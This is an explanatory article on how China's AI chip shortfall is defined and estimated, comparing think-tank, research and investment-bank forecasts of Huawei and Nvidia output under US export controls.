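# China's AI chip shortfall: how it is estimated and how US export controls affect it

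## What a chip shortfall is and how compute is counted

China's AI chip shortfall is the difference between the computing power Chinese AI developers would use and what they can get. It exists because the US government restricts sales of the fastest AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's, and because Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei, cannot yet make enough of their own. Published estimates of the shortfall vary widely, partly because analysts disagree about facts, such as how many chips smugglers bring in, and partly because they use the same name for different quantities and measure them in different units.

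An AI chip, loosely called a GPU, is a processor built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. It has two essential parts, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. A processor die does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the AI model, the input data and the results. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies, then place the stacks right beside the processor and connect them to it with thousands of short, densely packed wires. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, this arrangement moves far more data per second than ordinary memory connected through a circuit board. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip joins two large processor dies to eight stacks of HBM.

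Training a model and running it afterwards (inference) depend on these parts differently. Training is usually limited by arithmetic speed. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) divides inference into two stages. During "prefill", the chip processes the user's whole input, and arithmetic speed is again the limit. During "decode", the chip writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read the model from memory repeatedly, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions for this reason. The prefill version uses slower but more plentiful memory, and the decode version uses HBM, which is scarce.

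The United States has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls through export licences, so the government can allow or block sales of a single chip model. In January 2026, licensing made it possible again to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

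### Three meanings of "shortfall"

In its plainest sense, a shortfall is unmet demand, meaning the chips that Chinese buyers would use but cannot get. Nobody can observe unmet demand directly, but prices give a hint of it. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reported in April that servers with Nvidia's B300 chip were selling in China for about $1 million, compared with a US list price of around $550,000. A premium that large is good evidence that buyers want more chips than they can find, but it does not show how many more, and part of it presumably pays smugglers for their risk. Some buyers also drop out at $1 million a server, so any estimate of unmet demand depends on the price the estimator assumes.

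Other writers use "shortfall" to mean the gap between Chinese and American compute (computing power available for AI), leaving demand aside. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that, even on very generous assumptions about its factories, Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the think tank CSIS, counts all the AI chips in each country, 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China. The estimates differ so much because the first covers a single Chinese company's yearly production, while the second includes every chip in place, whoever made it.

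A third usage concerns self-sufficiency, the share of Chinese demand that Chinese-made chips meet. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), the market-research firm TrendForce forecast in August that domestic products would take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. The previous December, it had projected about half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Market share, however, compares Chinese-made chips with the chips buyers obtained, not the chips they wanted, so it rises if imports fall, even when Chinese developers gain no chips.

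An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose Chinese developers would use 100 units of compute. Chinese factories supply 30, licensed imports 10, smugglers 5 and rented data centres abroad 15, for a total of 60. American firms have 600. The US government then licenses the export of 20 more units to China, none of which would otherwise have gone to American firms.

| Measure | At first | With 20 more licensed units |
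|---|---|---|
| Unmet Chinese demand | 40 | 20 |
| US–China gap | 540 (10 to 1) | 520 (7.5 to 1) |
| Demand not met by Chinese-made chips | 70 | 70 |
| Chinese-made share of chips bought | 67% | 46% |

The new licences halve unmet demand but barely reduce the gap with the United States. They do not change self-sufficiency, while the domestic market share falls by 21 points. Someone who reports only the market share could describe the year as a setback for Chinese developers, even though their shortage eased.

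### The sum behind the estimates

Measuring unmet demand takes two steps of simple bookkeeping. The first is to add up the compute that Chinese developers can use, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on China and technology, does:

available compute = licensed imports + domestic production + smuggled chips + remote access

The second is to subtract that sum from demand:

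shortfall = demand − available compute

Remote access means that a Chinese firm uses chips in a data centre outside China. The firm does not own the chips, and the data centre may also serve American customers, so a total that includes remote access measures what Chinese developers can use, not what China possesses. Domestic production is also hard to delimit, because Huawei's chips count as Chinese-made even though many were built with foreign memory, some of it smuggled.

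Demand is harder to estimate than supply. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated demand by counting workloads, meaning the training and running of models that China's AI industry has to support. He intended the result as a cross-check on the supply total, and the two came out nearly equal. Counting workloads measures the compute needed for what developers already do, but it cannot easily capture the models they would have trained or the customers they would have served with more chips.

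### Counting in H100-equivalents

Counting chips is a poor way to measure computing power because chips differ widely in speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

The usual remedy is to express every chip as a number of Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. The H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on numbers stored in 8 bits. Dividing another chip's peak 8-bit speed by that figure gives its value in H100-equivalents (H100e):

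H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China under the export rules, performs 296 trillion such operations per second, so each counts as 0.15 of an H100. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 of them, or about 224,000 H100e. They also bought about 198,000 of the older A100 before the 2022 controls. Epoch AI lists the A100 at 624 trillion operations per second, or 0.32 of an H100, so these purchases come to about 62,000 H100e. China acquired more than seven times as many H20s as A100s but got less than four times as much compute from them.

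The conversion itself is uncertain for Chinese chips. Published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. A batch of 100,000 of these chips could therefore be worth from 28,000 to 40,000 H100e, even if everyone agreed on how many Huawei made.

Some forecasts use Nvidia's newer B300 as the unit, and the number of H100s that equal one B300 depends on how many bits the chips use to store each number. Chips work faster with fewer bits, but their results are less accurate. The B300 can use as few as 4 bits, while the H100 needs at least 8. The Institute for Progress equates 3.67 million B300-equivalents with 13.9 million H100-equivalents, or 3.8 H100s per B300, because it uses a BIS measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits and so takes the B300's 4-bit speed into account.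 At 8 bits, a B300 equals only about 2.3 to 2.5 H100s.

The choice of precision changes the estimated US–China gap. The think tank calculated that if China received no American chips, legally or otherwise, the United States would obtain 21 times as much newly made compute as China in 2026, counting at 8 bits, and 49 times as much if US developers made full use of 4-bit arithmetic. In December 2025, it knew of no leading lab that used the extra 4-bit speed to train models. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, written some months later, states that developers are training newer models at 4 bits. To the extent that they are, the 8-bit count understates the American lead.

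### What peak speed leaves out

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so they can understate how useful a chip like the H20 is. Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed to satisfy the export rules but gave it unusually fast memory. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* rates it 20 percent faster than the H100 at running models.

Rough arithmetic shows how a chip with 15 percent of the H100's peak speed can do this. An H200's memory delivers 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so reading a model with 48 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make it up), stored at one byte each, takes 10 milliseconds. Producing one token needs about two operations per parameter, which takes 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the processor is idle nearly all the time. At the H20's 296 trillion operations per second, the calculation would take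 0.3 milliseconds, still far less than the time needed to read the model. Operators narrow the gap between reading and calculation time by serving many users with each reading, and with enough users the H20's slower processor begins to matter. Still, if the 20 percent advantage holds, China's 1.5 million H20s could do the work of about 1.8 million H100s in running models, eight times their value in H100e.

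The gap between companies also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI modelled what Huawei could produce in 2026 using only Chinese-made HBM. In that scenario, Nvidia's output was nearly 200 times larger in arithmetic and 71 times larger in memory bandwidth. Arguments about how many users Chinese firms can serve should use the bandwidth figure.

The unit also doesn't measure networking. Developers train a large model on tens of thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results and wait while they do so. In Nvidia's current racks of 72 chips, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to its neighbours but only 100 gigabytes per second to chips outside the rack. The H800, which Nvidia sold in China for about a year, matched the H100 in arithmetic but had slower connections to other chips. ChinaTalk's tally counts each H800 as a full H100.

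*No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* illustrates this point with two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e, one as 1.55 million mostly modern chips and the other as roughly 7 million mostly weak ones. It concludes that only the first could train the next generation of leading models, because the second would lose too much time to communication between chips. The argument is right that weaker chips are a handicap, but the example was chosen to make the difference large. Huawei has worked on this weakness with CloudMatrix, a system that joins 384 chips into one fast network. Epoch AI considers such large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but has found too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that they make up for slower chips.

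Software can matter as much as any of this. Epoch AI cites measurements in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. An Ascend's H100e figure is therefore probably too high for training, while an H20's is much too low for running models.

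### Stock and flow

A stock is all the compute in place at a given date, and a flow is what arrives over a period. According to Epoch AI's sales data, the world's cumulative stock is about 20 million H100e, of which more than 10 million were sold in 2025. Because one year's sales make up about half of the stock, a country's share of it can change quickly.

Estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI can both be right, even though they seem to clash, because one measures a stock and the other a flow. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers have access to about 2.8 million H100e, around an eighth or more of the world total. That stock includes Nvidia chips bought under looser rules and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's figure covers only what one Chinese company adds in one year. It expects Huawei to add 880,000 H100e in 2026, against Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei's production were China's only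 source of new compute, China's total would keep growing while its share of the world's compute shrank.

The shortfall formula works only when supply and demand are measured on the same basis. An estimator can subtract this year's supply from this year's demand for additional chips, or the existing stock of chips from the total stock developers want. Subtracting one year's production from the total stock developers want overstates the shortfall because it leaves out the chips already in use.

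Chips also wear out, but the common estimates do not account for this. Epoch AI counts chips sold without subtracting retired ones, although it estimates that chips typically last three to six years. ChinaTalk does not subtract burned-out chips either. The A100 came out in 2020, so some of the 198,000 A100s in China's total may no longer be running.

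## The case that the shortfall is large and growing

Several analysts in Washington argue that China's shortfall is already large and will grow for years, because American chips are improving too fast for Chinese factories to compensate by making more chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made this case in December 2025, a week after the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China. The Institute for Progress reached much the same conclusion in October using a different calculation. Both published their estimates to argue against selling advanced chips to China.

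US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at a 7-nanometre production process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. Nvidia released its last 7-nanometre AI chip, the A100, in 2020. McGuire thinks Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C are already among the most powerful chips made with that process, so he expects little further improvement.

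Huawei's published plans partly support him. Both versions of the Ascend 950 have a lower rated speed than the older 910C, and Huawei does not plan to surpass the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027. In the meantime, McGuire calculates, Nvidia's best chip will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to seventeen times. Huawei is, however, catching up on the speed of connections between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's connections are over ten times faster than the standard ones used with the 910C. The custom links in Huawei's CloudMatrix system narrow this gap, though they still reach less than half of Nvidia's speed.

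### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

To compare the two companies' whole output, McGuire multiplied the number of chips each would make by their total processing performance (TPP), the BIS measure that the Institute for Progress also uses. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ran from 200,000 chips, the Commerce Department's figure, to 400,000. McGuire took 400,000 as his median case, then doubled it to see whether Huawei would close the gap even if nearly everyone had underestimated it. For Nvidia, he assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025 and growth of 50 percent a year after that, slower than its growth in 2025. His high case for Huawei looks like this:

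| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei as a share of Nvidia, by number of chips | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei as a share of Nvidia, by computing power | about 5% | about 4% | about 2% |

Huawei gains quickly on Nvidia in the number of chips but falls further behind in total computing power, because its average chip drops from more than a quarter as powerful as Nvidia's to about a twentieth. The decline in Huawei's share therefore depends on Nvidia delivering the chips on its roadmap on time and in volume. But even if the average Huawei chip stayed as powerful relative to Nvidia's as it was in 2025, Huawei would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027.

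The 2025 starting point is easy to check. The H100 and H200 have a TPP of about 15,800, and the Ascend 910C has about 80 percent of that, or 12,600. Huawei's 800,000 chips therefore total about 10 billion. About 80 percent of Nvidia's chips that year were Blackwells, for which the Institute for Progress uses an average TPP of 42,667. Including the older chips, Nvidia's total is about 168 billion. On these figures, Huawei's share is 6 percent, close to McGuire's 5 percent.

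McGuire also writes that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's computing power. This is true only if the increase starts from 2025. He forecasts that Huawei will make 4 million chips in 2027, which would give it 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power. A hundredfold increase from 800,000 chips would produce 80 million, twenty times that forecast, and bring Huawei to about 40 percent. Starting from the median case of 400,000 chips, it would reach about 20 percent. But a hundredfold increase on the 2027 forecast would give Huawei about twice Nvidia's computing power. From that base, Huawei would need 25 times as many chips to reach half of Nvidia's computing power and 50 times as many to match it.

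His simplifications mostly favour Huawei. He left out other companies, but Google would add more to the American side than the Chinese chip designer Cambricon would add to the Chinese side. On his figures, including both would lower the 2025 ratio from 5 percent to about 4 percent. He also used Huawei's rated speeds, but DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C has only about 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with the 80 percent that its TPP implies.

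McGuire's forecast for 2026 has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips is halfway between his median case and his high case, which he presented as very generous to Huawei. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce perhaps 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

### The parity shortfall

The Institute for Progress estimated the output of all American chip companies in B300-equivalents. It first used Nvidia's revenue, product mix and chip prices to estimate that the company produced 2.31 million in 2025. It then assumed that the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during 2026, from 3.34 million to 7.68 million, which would require Nvidia to make 4.34 million that year. Nearly all American AI chips need CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processor dies to their memory, and Nvidia uses 63 percent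 of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. The institute therefore divided 4.34 million by 0.63 to get an estimate of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for all US-designed chips in 2026.

For Huawei, the think tank relied on other forecasters, who disagreed even about whether production would rise or fall. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's production from 146,000 B300-equivalents in 2025 to 62,000 in 2026. Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000.

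Subtracting Huawei's output from the American total gives what can be called a parity shortfall, the extra chips China would have to make to match the United States:

6.89 million − 62,000 = 6.83 million B300-equivalents

6.89 million − 160,000 = 6.73 million B300-equivalents

The result is about 6.7 to 6.8 million, or roughly 26 million H100e at the think tank's conversion rate. Huawei's highest forecast is more than two and a half times its lowest, but using one instead of the other changes the shortfall by less than 2 percent, because American production accounts for nearly all of it. The same subtraction for 2025 gives 3.5 to 3.6 million, so this gap nearly doubles in a year.

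"American production" here means chips that American companies design. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and some go to buyers in other countries. The Institute for Progress assumes that US buyers get three-quarters of the chips that don't go to China, or about 5.2 million B300-equivalents if China gets none. It estimates that Chinese chip companies will make about 167,000 in total. If parity means that China makes as much new compute as American buyers receive, the shortfall is about 5 million.

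The Institute for Progress made these forecasts in October 2025, and later estimates are higher for both countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, or about 230,000 B300-equivalents at the institute's conversion rate, which is well above the institute's range. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e, while the institute's forecast comes to about 16 million. Huawei's production is probably more than the 1 to 2 percent of American output that the institute predicted, but the absolute gap is also larger.

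Chinese developers' needs could grow more slowly than American output, so a growing production gap does not by itself mean growing unmet demand. McGuire argues that demand for compute grows exponentially. The computing power used in the largest training runs has risen 4.2-fold a year since 2018, or nearly 18-fold every two years. In his high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but the later chips are weaker, so the total computing power it produces rises less than fivefold. If Chinese developers try to keep pace with the largest runs, Huawei's production will fall further behind their needs. But McGuire gives no figure for total Chinese demand, and the growth of the largest training runs is a poor substitute because much of a country's compute goes to running models, and developers who are short of chips can train smaller models.

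### What developers on each side use

The gap between the US and China is much smaller in the compute their developers use than in the chips their companies make. The Institute for Progress forecast that American chip companies would produce about 40 times as much as Chinese ones in 2026. Its paper *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute use at only about 8 to 1. Chinese firms make up much of the difference with American chips that they buy, smuggle or rent abroad.

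Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had roughly ten times China's compute, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the US advantage at 9 to 1 in October.

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* also finds that the gap is wider between leading developers. The five largest in the United States have about 10 times as much compute as the five largest in China, compared with 8 times for the two countries as a whole. Together, these ratios imply that China's top five hold a smaller share of their country's compute, about four-fifths the share that the American top five hold of theirs. If the American five held half of US compute, for example, the Chinese five would hold about 40 percent of China's.

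A large part of the world's compute belongs to this "everyone else". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-supplied developers together probably had access to less than half of the total. The national ratio is therefore a better guide to how widely each country can use AI, while the ratio between developers is a better guide to who can train the largest models. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry.

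### Signs of scarcity in China

Chinese companies' conduct suggests that they are short of chips. In January 2026, the developer Zhipu limited sales of its GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, because a new model had attracted users faster than the company could find compute. *算力资源紧张,国产AI如何补上“关键一环”* (崔, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, treated the announcement as typical of the industry. Zhao Lidong, the head of the Chinese chip company Enflame, told the newspaper that compute was scarce everywhere but that the gap was especially large in China. He has a reason to stress the shortage because his company sells AI chips.

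Large companies are buying whatever chips they can get. In October, *史上最大IPO临门，腾讯、阿里、字节抢卡*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, described Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance buying an Nvidia graphics card in bulk to run models, although the card is weaker than Nvidia's best data-centre chips.

By late November, buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips, and SMIC was working at 98 percent of capacity. Both figures come from one analyst, Benjamin Ho of the investment bank Maybank, cited in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The waiting time is the better evidence of unmet demand, because SMIC makes many kinds of chips and its high rate of use could partly reflect orders unrelated to AI. The rate does suggest that SMIC cannot quickly raise production with its existing equipment.

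The shortage may soon get worse. On 16 November, BIS announced rules that prohibit data centres outside the United States from supplying Chinese clients with large amounts of computing power without a licence. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent compute from their larger rivals.

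Some evidence is harder to reconcile with a severe shortage. Cheng Le, a law professor quoted in Science and Technology Daily, said some Chinese AI data centres leave many of their chips idle. According to the article, this is partly because incompatible systems make it difficult to move work from one provider's chips to another's. Some of the scarcity could therefore ease without new chips.

The Chinese government has also turned American chips away. McGuire thought its refusal to admit the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to win access to better chips. But in November 2026, almost a year after Washington agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was still withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. Another explanation, which Feith (2026) gives in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a US Senate committee,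 is that some officials want to force Chinese developers to rely on Huawei. If so, the refusals reflect how much scarcity the government will accept to build up its own industry, and they are weak evidence that developers have enough chips. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions.

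### Whether China needs parity

China may not need as much compute as the United States. CSIS compares the need for compute to nuclear deterrence, in which a country needs enough weapons to deter an attack but not as many as its rival. On this view, Chinese developers need a "critical mass" of chips, enough to train a model as large as the leading American ones. CSIS judged that China had enough to match a training run on about 100,000 chips, the size of xAI's cluster in Memphis, and possibly enough to keep pace as American developers moved to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. An 8-to-1 disadvantage would then matter little if the Chinese government or a large company could gather enough chips in one place.

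CSIS itself notes that the critical mass keeps rising, which weakens this argument. If the trend continues, training a single leading model will take millions of chips by 2030. China would then need far more compute than it has now just to stay competitive, even without trying to match the American total.

RAND responds differently, arguing that comparing the best models misses most of what compute is used for. It likens AI systems to remote employees. Two countries might have equally good models, but the one with ten times the compute could put about ten times as many of these workers to use. Parrack applies the same reasoning to AI research, where more compute supports more AI researchers and more experiments at once. This is only roughly proportional, because a developer with more efficient models gets more work from each chip. But as AI systems take over more of the work in companies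 and laboratories, total compute becomes more important relative to the size of the largest training run.

These replies give good reasons for China to want much more compute than it has, and for the United States to care about the ratio, but they do not show that Chinese companies would buy enough chips to reach parity if they could. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributes the difference mainly to the chip shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also blames a lack of capital, especially among start-ups. Chinese firms also have less income to spend. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, although more chips would presumably let them earn more.

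Money would probably be a serious limit on reaching parity. The Institute for Progress reports a price of about $53,000 for a B300, so 6.7 million of them would cost more than $350 billion, not including buildings and electricity. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Unmet demand at near-current prices is therefore probably well below the parity shortfall.

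## The case that Chinese chips will close the shortfall by about 2028

Investment banks are more optimistic because they measure the shortfall in money. They compare the amount Chinese companies will spend on AI chips with the value of the chips Chinese manufacturers can supply. By this measure, China can close the shortfall by making enough chips to meet its own companies' budgets, which are much smaller than American ones, even if it doesn't match American output.

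The research and brokerage firm Bernstein expects Chinese chips to close the shortfall in 2028. In *China's AI Accelerators*, Morgan Stanley analysts Chan, Yu and colleagues expect China to close most of it by 2030. Both firms write for investors choosing shares, and Morgan Stanley warns readers that it seeks business from the companies it covers.

### Bernstein's forecast

In its July 2025 report on Chinese AI chips, Bernstein calculated the shortage by subtracting expected supply, including foreign chips, from projected demand. Before the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 that April, the firm had projected that Chinese buyers would want $39.5 billion of AI chips in 2025. It estimated that the ban would leave them $12.6 billion short. When Washington allowed sales again in July, Bernstein expected Nvidia to recover $10.5 billion of lost H20 sales and to sell $2.8 billion of a new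 chip, the B30. It therefore raised its estimate of total supply to $37 billion and cut its estimate of the shortage by four-fifths, to $2.5 billion. Beijing later refused to admit the H20, so the real shortage was probably larger.

By December 2025, Bernstein had extended the forecast to 2028. Diakov, writing for the website Aigazine, gives the main figures:

| | 2025 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
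| Chinese demand | $37 billion | $69 billion | $88 billion |
| Supply from Chinese companies | $16 billion | $39 billion | $91 billion |
| Demand minus Chinese supply | $21 billion | $30 billion | −$3 billion |
| Chinese supply as a share of demand | 43% | 57% | 103% |

The gap in this table is the demand that Chinese-made chips do not meet, and imports can fill part of it. They filled much of it in 2025, when Nvidia still had 54 percent of the Chinese market, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). China could still be buying foreign chips in 2028 even if domestic supply matched demand. Bernstein expects Chinese companies to make 93 percent of sales that year, or $82 billion, which leaves about $6 billion for foreign suppliers and $9 billion of Chinese chips to export or store.

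In Bernstein's forecast, nearly all the improvement comes at the end. Bernstein puts Chinese supply at $19 billion in 2026, according to a post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a web forum about Chinese defence. Supply would then have to grow almost fivefold in two years. If that growth came one year late and Chinese companies supplied only $39 billion of chips in 2028, there would be a shortfall of $49 billion instead of a small surplus. Zuhair notes in *China’s AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand* that Bernstein assumes new factories and more high-bandwidth memory will arrive in time.

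In July 2025, Bernstein thought the shortage could end by 2027, with Chinese companies supplying 55 percent of the market and imports most of the rest. In December, it pushed that date back, expecting the shortage to last through 2027, although its forecast for the Chinese contribution that year had barely changed. It had also cut its forecast of Nvidia's market share in 2026 to 8 percent, and with so few imports, Chinese factories would have to close the gap nearly alone.

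### The gap in chips

Bernstein's $30 billion gap for 2027 is roughly 1.5 million chips at $20,000 each, or 750,000 at $40,000. Those prices fit Nvidia's chips. Chan and colleagues put the H200's price in China at $30,000, which would make the gap 1 million chips.

Chinese chips are much cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* lists each company's 2025 shipments, and the Chinese companies' shipments total about 1.6 million chips. Dividing Bernstein's $16 billion by that total gives an average price of just under $10,000, which is also what Chan and colleagues report for Huawei's 910C. At $10,000 per chip, the 2027 gap is 3 million chips.

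The same sum therefore represents different amounts of compute. A million H200s equal 1 million H100e, while 3 million 910Cs equal about 2.4 million H100e at their rated speed. Each is less than a tenth of the parity shortfall of roughly 26 million H100e for 2026, which is the main reason the banks' gap looks much easier to close.

Converted in this way, Bernstein's supply forecast is close to Epoch AI's for 2026 but far higher for 2028. Bernstein expected Huawei to sell about $12 billion of AI chips in 2026, which at $10,000 each would be 1.2 million 910Cs, or about 960,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates 880,000. The $91 billion Bernstein forecasts for 2028 would be about 7 million H100e if it were all 910Cs at the same price, nearly a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, without foreign memory, will produce only about 1 percent as much as Nvidia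 in 2028, and other Chinese companies cannot plausibly make up the difference. Either Chinese chipmakers will obtain far more memory than Epoch AI assumes, their chips will become far more expensive for the compute they provide, or Bernstein's 2028 figure is much too high.

### Morgan Stanley's ratio

Chan and colleagues at Morgan Stanley expect China's self-sufficiency ratio to rise from 33 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in 2030.

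They estimate demand from the investment budgets of cloud companies, telecom operators, state-owned enterprises and governments. For 2030 they start with $130 billion of spending on cloud infrastructure. They assume that 90 percent of this goes on servers, that AI servers make up 85 percent of server spending, and that AI chips are 80 percent of an AI server's value. This leaves about $80 billion for AI chips. They also assume that the big cloud companies put 30 percent of their investment into data centres abroad. Excluding that share presumably explains most of the drop from $80 billion to their final figure of $67 billion.

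The ratio depends heavily on how fast these budgets grow. Chan and colleagues put Chinese cloud investment at $45 billion in 2024, $74 billion in 2025 and $105 billion in 2026. Growth would then have to slow to between 5 and 6 percent a year for investment to reach only $130 billion in 2030. Their forecast of chip demand also grows more slowly over time, rising from $50 billion in 2026 to $58 billion in 2027 and $62 billion in 2028. Bernstein's figure for 2028 is 42 percent higher. If Chinese companies keep raising their budgets quickly, the same number of Chinese chips will cover a much smaller share of demand.

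Morgan Stanley has revised its forecast of the ratio several times. In a 2025 report that 崔 cites, it expected about 82 percent by 2027. That December, according to Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China* (2025), it expected the ratio to rise to 50 percent, although it had just raised its forecast of AI chip revenue for 2026 and 2027. A later forecast, summarised by the Vietnamese site index.vn, put the ratio at 76 percent in 2030, with Chinese companies selling $51 billion of chips. The April 2026 report raised these figures to 86 percent and about $58 billion. The bank has become more optimistic during 2026, but it now expects China to pass 80 percent around 2030, about three years later than it forecast in 2025.

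Goldman Sachs expects the shortfall to narrow even more slowly. It counts wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, made with processes of 7 nanometres or better. According to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026), the bank expects China's supply to grow by 46 percent a year and the shortfall to fall from 92 percent of demand in 2025 to 34 percent in 2035. Supply would then be about 44 times larger after ten years, but the share of demand met would rise only from 8 to 66 percent, so Goldman must expect demand to grow more than fivefold.

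Goldman and Bernstein could both be right, because phone and car makers also need advanced wafers. If the government gave AI chips priority, China could have enough of them while other industries went short. But Goldman's forecast shows how much competition there will be for the same factories.

### How 40 percent and 90 percent can describe the same year

The banks' figures imply that Chinese chips will meet about 40 percent of demand in 2026, while TrendForce puts their share of the high-end market that year at nearly 90 percent. The figures differ mostly because they are shares of different totals.

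Bernstein's forecast for 2026 shows how Chinese companies' share of sales differs from their share of demand. Bernstein expected Huawei's $12 billion to be about half of all sales, so the whole market would be about $24 billion. TMTPost reports that Bernstein gave Nvidia 8 percent and AMD about 12 percent, which leaves 80 percent for Chinese companies, or $19 billion, the same amount as in the forum post. But Morgan Stanley puts demand in 2026 at $50 billion, and Bernstein's own figure must be similar, since it lies between $37 billion in 2025 and $69 billion in 2027. Chinese companies would therefore have 80 percent of sales while meeting 38 percent of demand, and buyers would go without about $26 billion of chips.

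If foreign companies sold only $2 billion of chips instead of $5 billion, the Chinese share of sales would rise to 90 percent, and unmet demand would grow to $29 billion. Something like this seems to have happened. Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

Estimates of Chinese companies' market share also depend on how the market is defined. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's June forecast that Chinese companies will have nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. Chip suppliers such as Huawei account for 56 percent, and chips that internet companies design for themselves account for 23 percent. TrendForce put foreign suppliers' share of this market at 34 percent for 2025, but in shipment figures that Tom's Hardware attributes to the same firm, Nvidia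 and AMD supplied 59 percent of the AI chips sold in China that year. Comparing the 59 percent with TrendForce's 2026 forecast would greatly overstate how fast Chinese companies are gaining share.

Even so, Chinese output is growing quickly, which is the best evidence that the optimists may be right about supply. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to rise by more than 83 percent in 2026. At that rate, Huawei's shipments would rise from 812,000 chips to about 1.5 million, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, and all Chinese companies together would ship about 3 million. At 2025 prices, those 3 million chips would be worth around $29 billion, well above the $19 billion in Bernstein's forecast.

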